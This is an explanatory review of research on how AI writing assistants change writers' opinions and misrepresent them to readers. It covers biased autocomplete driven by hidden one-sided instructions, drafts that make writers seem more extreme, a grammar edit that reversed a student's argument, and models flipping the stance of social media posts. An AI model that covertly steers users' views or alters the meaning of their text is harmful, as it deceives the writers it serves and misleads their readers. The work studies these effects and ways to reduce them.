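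People may not behave like that reviewer, but an experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, had a similar result. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% were right. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and 70.6% were right. A third group, who also received an overview of how to instruct the model, took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% were right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have seen little reason to check an answer that no client would use.

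## Can suggestions change a writer's opinions even when the writer may reject them?

One of the eye surgeons feared that AI text could change what people think. If it can, a person might check every sentence, keep only the ones they agree with, and still sign something they would have disputed an hour earlier. Most of the evidence comes from inline suggestions, which writers often see before they have decided what to say. The experiments deal with public controversies, where there is no correct answer to count errors against, so they measure how far people's views moved.

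### Writing about social media with a one-sided assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another, or keep typing.

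The software added a hidden instruction to the participant's text before sending it to the model. For one assisted group, the instruction told the model to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other, why it is bad. In early trials, the model stopped arguing for its assigned side when the writer argued strongly for the opposite one, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested took the intended side.

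A separate group of 500 people judged what opinions the finished posts expressed. People who wrote alone were mildly critical, calling social media bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. The favourable assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence described social media as good, and the critical assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence described it as bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assisted group differed from the people who wrote alone by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

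People paid $1.50 for a six-minute task may accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and this did contribute to the difference. It was 0.38 among those who finished in under 160 seconds, but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so the freedom to reject suggestions did have some effect.

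People can write a one-sided post without changing their minds, so Jakesch and colleagues asked everyone in a later survey whether social media was good for society. Of the people who had written alone, 35% said yes and 33% said no, while 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said yes. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. These shifts were less than half the effect on the posts, so much of the assistants' influence on the writing probably didn't change the writers' opinions.

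The control group had no assistant, so its differences from the other groups might partly reflect the effect of seeing any suggestions, whatever they recommended. Using two assistants with opposing views mostly rules out this explanation, because the mere presence of suggestions should have pushed both assisted groups in the same direction, but their opinions diverged.

Only 10% of writers noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it shared their view, and 30% noticed when it opposed their view. Even among writers whose view it opposed, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about 20% of the writers who disagreed with the assistant thought it had influenced their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed with it.

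### Five more topics and a list of arguments

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people. They preregistered both, recording their plans in advance, and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some had suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Another group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then filled in a survey that mixed a question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to disguise the study's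 purpose.

The scale ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". People who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone. They also moved further than those who had read the list. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the group moved one step, or that one person in eight went from a firm no to a firm yes.

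The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

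This time, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked for people's opinions weeks in advance. In the 2023 experiment, they had asked people only at the end what they had thought at the beginning, when the assistants had already influenced their answers. Compared with their earlier opinions, people who used the AI moved towards its position, while the control group did not shift.

About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and few recognised the bias. The researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci, another of the researchers, had expected the warning to work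 because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

The result is strong evidence against relying on a warning to protect writers. It doesn't quite show that people can't defend themselves when they know about the bias, since the experiment tested particular warnings and could have missed a small benefit. Someone who knows that an assistant leans one way still has to decide what to do with each suggestion, and a one-sided suggestion can also be sensible.

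### Moving without accepting a word

Roughly 30% of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested text, but their attitudes also moved towards the AI's position.

This is a problem for anyone who treats the option to edit as a safeguard. A program comparing the suggestions with the finished essays would find no model text in these people's writing and classify it as entirely their own. Deleting a wrong dose from a draft protects the patient even if the clinician remembers the number, but a writer who dismisses an argument has still read it and may still be thinking about it when they compose the next sentence.

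This finding is less certain than the main result because participants were not randomly assigned to accept or reject suggestions. Those who accepted none may have differed from the control group in other ways. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that also happened here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the AI's position than average, and a simple comparison would understate how far they moved. But some may have rejected the suggestions because they already favoured testing and had plenty to say about it, in which case the comparison would overstate the shift.

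### New information, self-persuasion or attention

The suggestions could have changed writers' opinions in at least three ways. They may have given people arguments they hadn't considered, as a newspaper article might. The act of writing an argument may also have persuaded the writers of it. Or the suggestions may have directed attention to one side, so that writers thought about the benefits of testing and never considered the drawbacks.

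Williams-Ceci described several versions of self-persuasion to Dolan. Under *cognitive dissonance*, people change the attitude they report to match what they have just written. Under *self-perception*, they infer what they think from what they wrote, much as an observer would. Under *biased scanning*, writing about one side makes its arguments come to mind more easily. This last version is hard to distinguish from the attention explanation.

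The comparisons eliminate some simple accounts but don't settle on one:

| Comparison | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete or a list of the AI's arguments | Autocomplete moved attitudes more | That new information explains the whole shift |
| People who accepted no text or people who wrote alone | Those who accepted nothing had moved | That only people who insert the model's words are affected |
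| Earlier or later sentences in a post | Posts leaned the assistant's way from the first sentence | That the arguments won writers over only gradually |
| Slow writers or people who wrote alone | The slow writers' posts still leaned the assistant's way | That haste explains the whole effect on the writing |

The comparison with the list is the most informative, though it changes more than one thing. People read the list once, before they began, and may have forgotten much of it while writing. Autocomplete offers an argument while the writer is looking for something to say, and fits it to what they have just typed. Its greater influence might come from that timing rather than from the act of writing. A cleaner test would show people the same suggestions at the same moments but give them no way to insert the text. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*,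 an earlier version of the paper, makes the more cautious claim that the added information does not fully explain the influence.

Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether people went along with the assistant out of something like politeness. Most participants thought it was knowledgeable, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to comply.

Self-persuasion may have affected even the people who accepted no suggestions, since they could have written the model's ideas in their own words. Checking this requires looking at how people write while suggestions keep appearing.

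### "I could take it back"

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The interviewer played each writer a recording of their session, paused it when a suggestion appeared or the writer accepted one, and asked what they had been thinking.

Many of them said that when they paused to think, a sentence would appear, and they would start judging it instead of finishing the thought. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Judging a sentence was also easier than inventing one. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing* because the writer asks "Do I agree with this suggestion?" instead of "What do I think about this?"

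Writers can agree with each suggestion they accept and still end up making a different argument from the one they planned. One participant had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions on fake news, mental health and harassment, later reasoning that "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". That was probably true of each suggestion on its own. The writer could reject any of them, but could not consider favourable suggestions that the assistant never made.

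The participants nevertheless said they felt in charge because they could edit the text. One had noticed drifting away from an initially neutral position but didn't mind, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". Another denied being influenced because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Being able to change the text later seems to have made these writers more comfortable accepting it. Interviews can't establish that they would have been stricter without that option, but the pattern is worrying because many organisations offer the same option as their main protection.

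Comfort also led to less reading. One participant read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began to trust them and pressed the tab key without reading to the end. In the earlier formula, *r*, the share of text read attentively, had fallen within a single short essay.

When people did edit, they tended to keep the idea and change the phrasing. One described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Another deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure whether the positives outweighed the negatives, but this edit arguably made the claim stronger.

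Some writers resisted the suggestions. One noticed how positive they were and decided not to rely on them, and a trained writer typed fast enough to stop them from appearing. But the first writer also wanted to argue against points in the suggestions, and another participant reported the same urge. The suggestions therefore had some influence on what these two wrote about, even though they kept their own opinions.

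### Writing about the suggested topics in one's own words

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, using a language model to sort the suggestions and the finished text into 20 topics. The participants were mostly the same people whose opinions had shifted, so the analysis explains the earlier result more than it confirms it.

Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text by people who used it. They wrote about half of that text themselves. Across all topics, people who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. This would explain how suggestions can affect even people who reject all of them.

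The figure of 1.65 needs some care, because an autocomplete tool continues what the writer has begun. Someone who starts a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction, even if the assistant has no influence on them. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because people were assigned their assistant at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and those with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world.

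Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the theory that news coverage influences which issues people consider important even when it doesn't decide their conclusions. They argue that writers may then complete the persuasion themselves by adding personal examples. A writer who accepts a general claim and supports it with a story about their own family is likely to find the resulting argument convincing.

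Suggestions can also be useful. One participant said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own, and a balanced assistant might give people more to think about. In these sessions, though, people with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people without one.

The writers also saved little time. On average, they took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session, so reading them probably took up much of the time saved on typing.

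### Would an ordinary assistant do the same?

Every assistant described so far was secretly instructed to favor one side. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the persuasive effects may depend on those instructions, and that possibility is the most serious objection to applying the results to everyday software.

Ordinary models do have leanings. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) had eight models write about 212 neutrally described political issues, using a thousand request templates based on real users' requests. On 111 of the issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts leaned the same way, for or against. Hardly anyone wants balance on some of these, such as domestic violence. But only 25 of the 212 issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, so at least 86 of the 111 are about other subjects. The models date from late 2024, however, and they wrote whole texts instead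 of finishing someone else's sentences.

A model's political leaning does not necessarily change users' opinions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), 1,523 Americans discussed policies on guns, immigration, policing and taxes with a chatbot for three minutes each. For each topic, the researchers chose the models with the most liberal and most conservative measured positions. When they told the models to argue for a side, participants' opinions shifted by 10.6 percentage points more than when the same models had no such instruction. Without the instruction, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

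By contrast, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports that a chatbot meant to be neutral unexpectedly moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support. The result from Aldahoul and colleagues deserves more weight because they had preregistered the effect of unsteered models as their main question.

Both of these studies used conversations, whereas an autocomplete suggestion can end up in a text with the writer's name on it. If self-persuasion matters, a weak lean could have more effect through autocomplete than in a chat. But it could also have less, because GPT-3's suggestions matched the views of strongly opinionated writers until Jakesch and colleagues added the second instruction. An ordinary assistant may therefore mostly reinforce firm opinions and have more influence on people who are undecided. An experiment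 that compared ordinary autocomplete with none, and measured attitudes before and after, would help settle this.

A model can also change the position a person puts in writing without pushing them toward either side. In the user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. This finding is about the text, and a writer may still hold a firm opinion that the essay no longer expresses.

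For now, the autocomplete experiments are better evidence that the owner of a writing tool could change writers' opinions on purpose than that existing tools do so by accident. Doing it on purpose would be easy, since the researchers needed only a couple of short instructions, which users could not see and mostly did not suspect.

### Paid volunteers, lasting effects and the size of the shift

The participants in the 2023 experiment were paid volunteers from an online panel. Six in ten leaned liberal, and what they wrote had no real consequences. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but not representative of people such as legislators' aides or doctors. People may consider each suggestion more carefully when they write under their own names, and less carefully when they have forty emails to answer. In the experiment, the fastest writers' posts showed the largest differences.

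The researchers also picked social media because people have mixed feelings about it and are willing to discuss it. The second study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues included the death penalty, on which opinions are usually firmer.

Participants sometimes guess an experiment's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what their study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues hid their main question among others. Their warnings that the assistant was biased provide a further check, because they revealed much of the study's purpose. If participants had been trying to please the researchers, the warnings should have changed their responses, but the shift in opinions did not shrink.

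How long the effect lasts is unknown. Both studies measured attitudes only in the short term, and Jakesch and colleagues thought their participants' shift was probably temporary. Even a temporary shift could matter if the writer signs and sends a letter while it lasts. Neither study tested whether people who use the same assistant every day drift further over time or learn to ignore its suggestions.

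Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which campaign advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale. The autocomplete shift of almost half a point is about ten times as large. This comparison makes autocomplete look more persuasive than it is, because voters often have settled views of candidates, while few people have thought hard about standardised testing.

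No one, including the writer, could tell from a single survey answer whether the assistant's suggestions had changed it. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the shift of 0.22 standard deviations in the 2023 survey means that a randomly chosen person who had used the favourable assistant would have a more favourable view than a randomly chosen person who had written alone about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

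Naaman is more concerned about millions of people using the same biased model, and told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. That number may well be right for a close race, but the shift in opinion would have to last until polling day, carry over from an issue to a vote, and persist despite everything else voters read in the meantime. These experiments measured none of that. They also didn't cover the people who read the finished text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examined those people's opinions separately in a study of 7,996 readers.

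## Does a text the writer has approved still say what the writer meant?

A writer can approve a text that misrepresents their opinion to readers, even if the opinion itself hasn't changed. The writer is the only person who could object, and they have already approved the text. One way to check for this is to have the same person express an opinion with and without a model, then compare how strangers interpret each version.

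### Two versions of the same opinion

For *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied 1,501 British adults in the summer of 2025. Each writer received three political propositions, on subjects such as immigration and healthcare. The writers rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from only the rating, only the reasons or only the writer's paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then to choose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

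Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. The median edit similarity was 0.96. This must be the median for the edited paragraphs only, because 77% were unchanged and the median for all paragraphs would therefore be 1. In a paragraph of 800 characters, a similarity of 0.96 means a change of about 30 characters, or five or six words.

Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63.0% of the 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience can't explain much of the preference for the AI paragraphs, since the writers had already written their own.

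The edit rate stayed below 30% even when the model received only the writer's rating of a proposition, such as 80 out of 100, and had to make up the reasons for it. These writers had just listed their own reasons, yet most left the model's unchanged. They may have agreed with the model's reasons on reading them, but they had not set out to give them.

### What readers thought of the writers

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 characteristics of the text and its writer, without knowing that AI was involved. The main comparison used the AI paragraphs as edited and left out cases where the writer preferred their own version. It measured *distortion*, a systematic difference between how readers perceive a writer from AI-assisted text and from the writer's own words.

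The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find each kind of change, from 0 to 100, with 50 as the midpoint.

| With AI, the writing or writer seemed | Change in readers' ratings (100-point scale) | Writers' average tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +22.7 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.0 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.3 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their political opinion | +4.3 | 35.0 |

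Readers also rated the writers as more confident (+7.4) and more optimistic (+9.5), and the odds that readers assumed a higher level of education were 5.3 times as high. All 29 differences were statistically significant, but with this many ratings even trivial differences would be.

The distortion decreased as the model received more information. Across the 20 characteristics rated from 0 to 100, it averaged 10.2 points when the model had only the rating, and 4.5 when the model had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to rewrite it.

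A person's own paragraph can also misrepresent what they think. Someone who writes awkwardly may seem less sure of an opinion than they are, and a model could correct that. Röttger and colleagues therefore compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is better evidence of misrepresentation than the differences in the table, which could have come from AI making the impressions more accurate.

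Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes similar evidence from a different kind of text. Researchers analyzed writing by people who had completed a questionnaire about their personal traits, and could infer those traits less accurately after language models had edited the writing.

### Objecting to an effect and approving it

About 69% of the writers gave a tolerance below 50 for AI making their politics seem more extreme, and about 45% objected to seeming more moderate. Writers preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases. Since every writer contributed three cases, those who objected to seeming more extreme also account for about 69% of the cases. At least 69 + 63 − 100 = 32% of the cases must therefore involve one of them preferring the AI's version.

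This is less contradictory than it looks, because the 4.3 points are an average and some of those paragraphs will not have made their writer seem more extreme. A writer also can't see a shift of that size by reading, since measuring it took thousands of paragraphs with about ten readers each.

The writers may not have known that AI has this effect, or they may have accepted it in exchange for clearer prose. To find out, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a disclaimer before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, the disclaimer said that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, or both. Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI paragraph to their own 57.8% of the time. None of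 the disclaimers changed either figure significantly.

The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, but their experiment is evidence only against ignorance of the general tendency. That result is consistent with the failure of warnings about biased autocomplete. A writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate still doesn't know whether it has exaggerated in the paragraph on the screen, or by how much. With roughly 500 paragraphs in each group, the experiment could also have missed a change of about five percentage points in the edit rate.

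### Correcting the model instead of the writer

If writers can't see the distortion, developers might remove it before the draft reaches them. A third experiment, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tested two ways to do this. The model always worked from the list of reasons, which had produced an especially strong shift towards extremity in the first study.

The simpler method added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI assistance makes opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should preserve the writer's position. The average shift was 6.2 points with the added text and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

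The other method, reranking, has the model write ten candidate paragraphs and picks one. It relies on two *reward models*, which here are models trained to predict readers' ratings. One predicts where readers would place each candidate on the 0–100 scale of agreement. The other uses the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers would place the paragraph the writer would have written alone. For each candidate, the software calculates:

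δ = |candidate's predicted position − 50| − |writer's predicted position − 50|

A positive δ means the candidate seems more extreme than the writer's own text. The software picks the candidate with the smallest *w* × |δ|, where *w* is 0.688 if δ is positive and 0.448 otherwise. These weights reflect the shares of writers who objected to seeming more extreme and to seeming more moderate, respectively.

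Suppose the writer's predicted position is 70, 20 points from neutral. A candidate at 75 has a δ of 5 and a score of 3.4. A candidate at 63 has a δ of −7 and a score of 3.1, so the software ranks it higher even though it is further from the writer's position. The formula also ignores which side a text is on. A candidate at 30 would argue the opposite case and still get a perfect score of zero, so the method depends on the model following the writer's reasons to keep the text on the writer's side.

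Reranking reduced the shift from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. It also removed about 27% of the gain in clarity and a similar share of the gain in confidence, both of which writers had liked. Readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme, so filtering against extremity also removes some clarity and confidence.

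Röttger and colleagues think this explains the drop in preference, and it probably does in part. Asking a model for several candidates at once may also have produced slightly worse paragraphs. A comparison with candidates picked at random would show how much of the drop came from the filter. Either way, a company that sells writing software has little reason to adopt a change that makes customers like its drafts less.

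### Essays that stop taking a side

In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the text moved in the other direction. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write alone and 55 to have access to GPT-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked. In the group with access, 28 people generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and 27 relied on it more heavily.

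Another model classified each essay's position. The increase of nearly 70% in neutral essays, mentioned earlier, is the difference between heavy users and people who wrote alone. It is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%.

Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more inclined to let the model write, in which case their essays would have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If heavy use causes neutrality, the group with access should have a larger share of neutral essays than the control group. If indecisive people chose heavy use, the light users should be less neutral than the control group, which would offset the heavy users and leave the overall shares about equal.

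The two studies may have reached opposite results because their models received different information about the writer's view. In the British study, the model was always given the writer's position and argued for it. Writers in the American study could give the model an open question without stating their own view, and a model asked whether money leads to happiness will often present both sides. A model may therefore exaggerate a position the writer states, but produce a text that takes no position if the writer doesn't state one.

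Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied with the result. This is some evidence that people knowingly accept these losses when they approve AI text.

### When the writer asks only for grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested a more cautious use of AI, in which a person writes the whole text and a model only edits it. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

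One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked for grammar edits, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the comparison, so it no longer supports the student's conclusion. Claude also removed "perhaps". Someone checking the edit for grammar would find nothing wrong with it.

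The researchers measured changes in meaning across all the essays with *embeddings*, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Even with the grammar instruction, the models changed the essays' meaning significantly. But the models also had the expert's comments, many of which concerned content, and a model that receives objections to an argument may try to address them as well as fix the grammar. Without the comments, the meaning changed only about a third as much (0.010–0.013 on one measure, compared with 0.033–0.042).

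The results for "minimal" edits need similar caution. For these edits, the models were instructed to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which allows a complete rewrite. The experiment shows that asking for grammar edits can change what a text claims, but it doesn't show how often this happens when a model is asked only for grammar edits.

### A change of style or a change of meaning?

Other researchers find that models mostly preserve content when they edit. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, and longer, more varied words. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but did not change their direction. The average similarity in meaning between the original and the rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the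 model, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts and likewise found that models kept the core content while making writing styles more alike.

Van Nuenen used the same embedding model, MiniLM, as Abdulhai and colleagues, but they drew opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from their different comparisons. A rewritten story is much closer to its original than to somebody else's story, but a model's revision of an essay moves it much further from the original than the student's own revision does. These findings are compatible. Neither comparison is well suited to catching the reversed sentence about self-driving cars. The two versions share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding would probably place them close together.

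A measure designed to detect which side a text takes gives less reassuring results. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that were told to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). With GPT-5.6 Luna, 18.8% of the posts against feminism came out in favour of it, while only 0.9% went the other way. With Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, the figures were 60.8% and 0.4%. On most other topics, GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts.

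The classifiers agreed with human labels on only 82% of the posts about feminism, so some of these reversals are probably classification errors. For example, the classifiers may have labeled a rude post as supportive after the model made it polite. Also, no person reviewed the posts, and most writers would presumably notice if their post argued for the other side.

For that reason, the main analysis leaves out the reversals and covers smaller shifts, which a writer could more easily approve. In one example, a sarcastic post complained that wanting a better world apparently made its feminist author ugly. The improved version dropped the sarcasm and proudly declared that speaking up for equality made the author beautiful. The score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

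### What the changes do to readers

Röttger and colleagues tested whether such differences affect how readers treat the writer. They gave 802 readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and let them pass any part of it to the writer. The writer would supposedly receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so passing on more money indicated more trust. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further towards the position in the text, on a 100-point scale.

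Both effects were concentrated in the paragraphs with the most distortion:

| Advantage of AI-assisted text | Low distortion | High distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 20p) | +0.58p | +2.49p |
| Persuasion (out of 100 points) | No significant difference | +2.87 |

The researchers take this to mean that the effects come specifically from distortion. But their distortion score averages the changes in 20 ratings, and clarity and informativeness count as much as extremity. A pair of paragraphs can therefore score high just because the writer's own version was vague and the AI's was well argued. Readers may have been responding to better writing, and some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

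Small changes could matter more if they spread. Tsirtsis and colleagues model a social network in which AI edits everyone's posts:

next opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in neighbours' edited posts

Here λ measures how stubborn people are. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50, λ is 0.2, and the AI moves each post 5% of the way towards 1. The first edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.525. But people respond to the edited posts, and the AI then edits their responses, so opinions eventually settle at about 0.58, a total shift more than three times the size of the first. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone uses the same kind of editing and that no one learns to discount it.

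### Can approval be an informed choice?

In 52.1% of the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph (1,477 cases, or about a third of the total), they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. This is believable, because many people find it hard to put a view into words but recognise a good statement of it at once, which is partly why politicians employ speechwriters. Writers might also accept appearing a few points more extreme if the paragraph is much clearer. If so, the low edit rate reflects satisfaction with the drafts.

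People's reasons for preferring a text are not very reliable evidence, though. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One person chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the substituted answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

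Those participants had no personal stake in the answers. The British writers were judging statements of their own political views and had their own paragraphs to compare them with, so they were probably harder to fool. Earlier research cited by Wu found that people noticed between a third and a half of such swaps in statements about their moral or political attitudes. At that rate, a writer could still easily approve a statement of someone else's position and sincerely explain why it is their own.

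Three tests could help to separate an informed choice from a change that the writer missed:

| Test | If approval is informed | If writers miss the change |
|---|---|---|
| For the 1,477 cases, compare readers' impressions with the opinion the writer reported before seeing the AI paragraph | The AI paragraph brings readers closer to the writer's opinion | It takes them further away |
| Show writers how readers interpreted both paragraphs, then let them edit and choose again | Most keep the AI paragraph | Many edit it or switch to their own |
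| Secretly make the AI paragraph more or less extreme by a known amount | Writers restore their position or reject the paragraph | They approve it as often as before |

The first test uses the earlier rating because AI text can change the writer's own opinion. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made readers' impressions less accurate, which favours the second explanation for writers in general. The people who said the AI paragraph expressed their view better could be an exception.

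The second test would give writers the specific information that the disclaimers lacked. Its results would be more convincing if the participants were people with something to lose, such as councillors answering letters under their own names.

The third would also measure how large a change has to be before writers object. Someone who corrects a 20-point shift but misses a 4-point shift has some control over what the text says, and an organisation could then decide whether that much control is enough for the letters it sends.

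## What makes people check AI drafts more carefully?

An organisation whose reviewers miss too much can change what it tells them, what they must do before accepting text, what the screen points out, or when the draft appears. Any of these could simply make people suspicious of everything, so that they reject good text along with bad. A better measure of careful checking is a difference:

gap = share of sound suggestions accepted − share of flawed suggestions accepted

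Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything has a gap of zero. A perfect reviewer has a gap of 100 percentage points.

### Telling people to be careful

Warnings did not protect writers from biased autocomplete, and disclaimers did not make the British writers edit more. A reminder worked better in an experiment where the questions had right answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two photographs of jars. They answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong about half the time on the logic questions.

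One group saw the advice alone, and a second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with the words the model had been least certain about in colour. The rest saw only an argument for an answer, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

| Advice on the logic questions | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
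| With uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

*Cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.*

Colouring words and withholding the answer made people follow less bad advice, but people also seem to have followed less good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between the two (p = 0.04), and no remedy improved it on the bean question. With three remedies and two tasks, one result at that level could easily be due to chance. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups.

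The disclaimer may also have worked because a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer. Verifying a claim about a patient requires opening the record, and people warned that a paragraph exaggerates their political views have nothing to look up. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that never changes, much as hospital staff start ignoring alarms that are usually false.

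### Making people stop and think

Medicine has long used *cognitive forcing functions*, which are steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. They are more intrusive than a warning. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice, and much of the later work on friction builds on its experiment.

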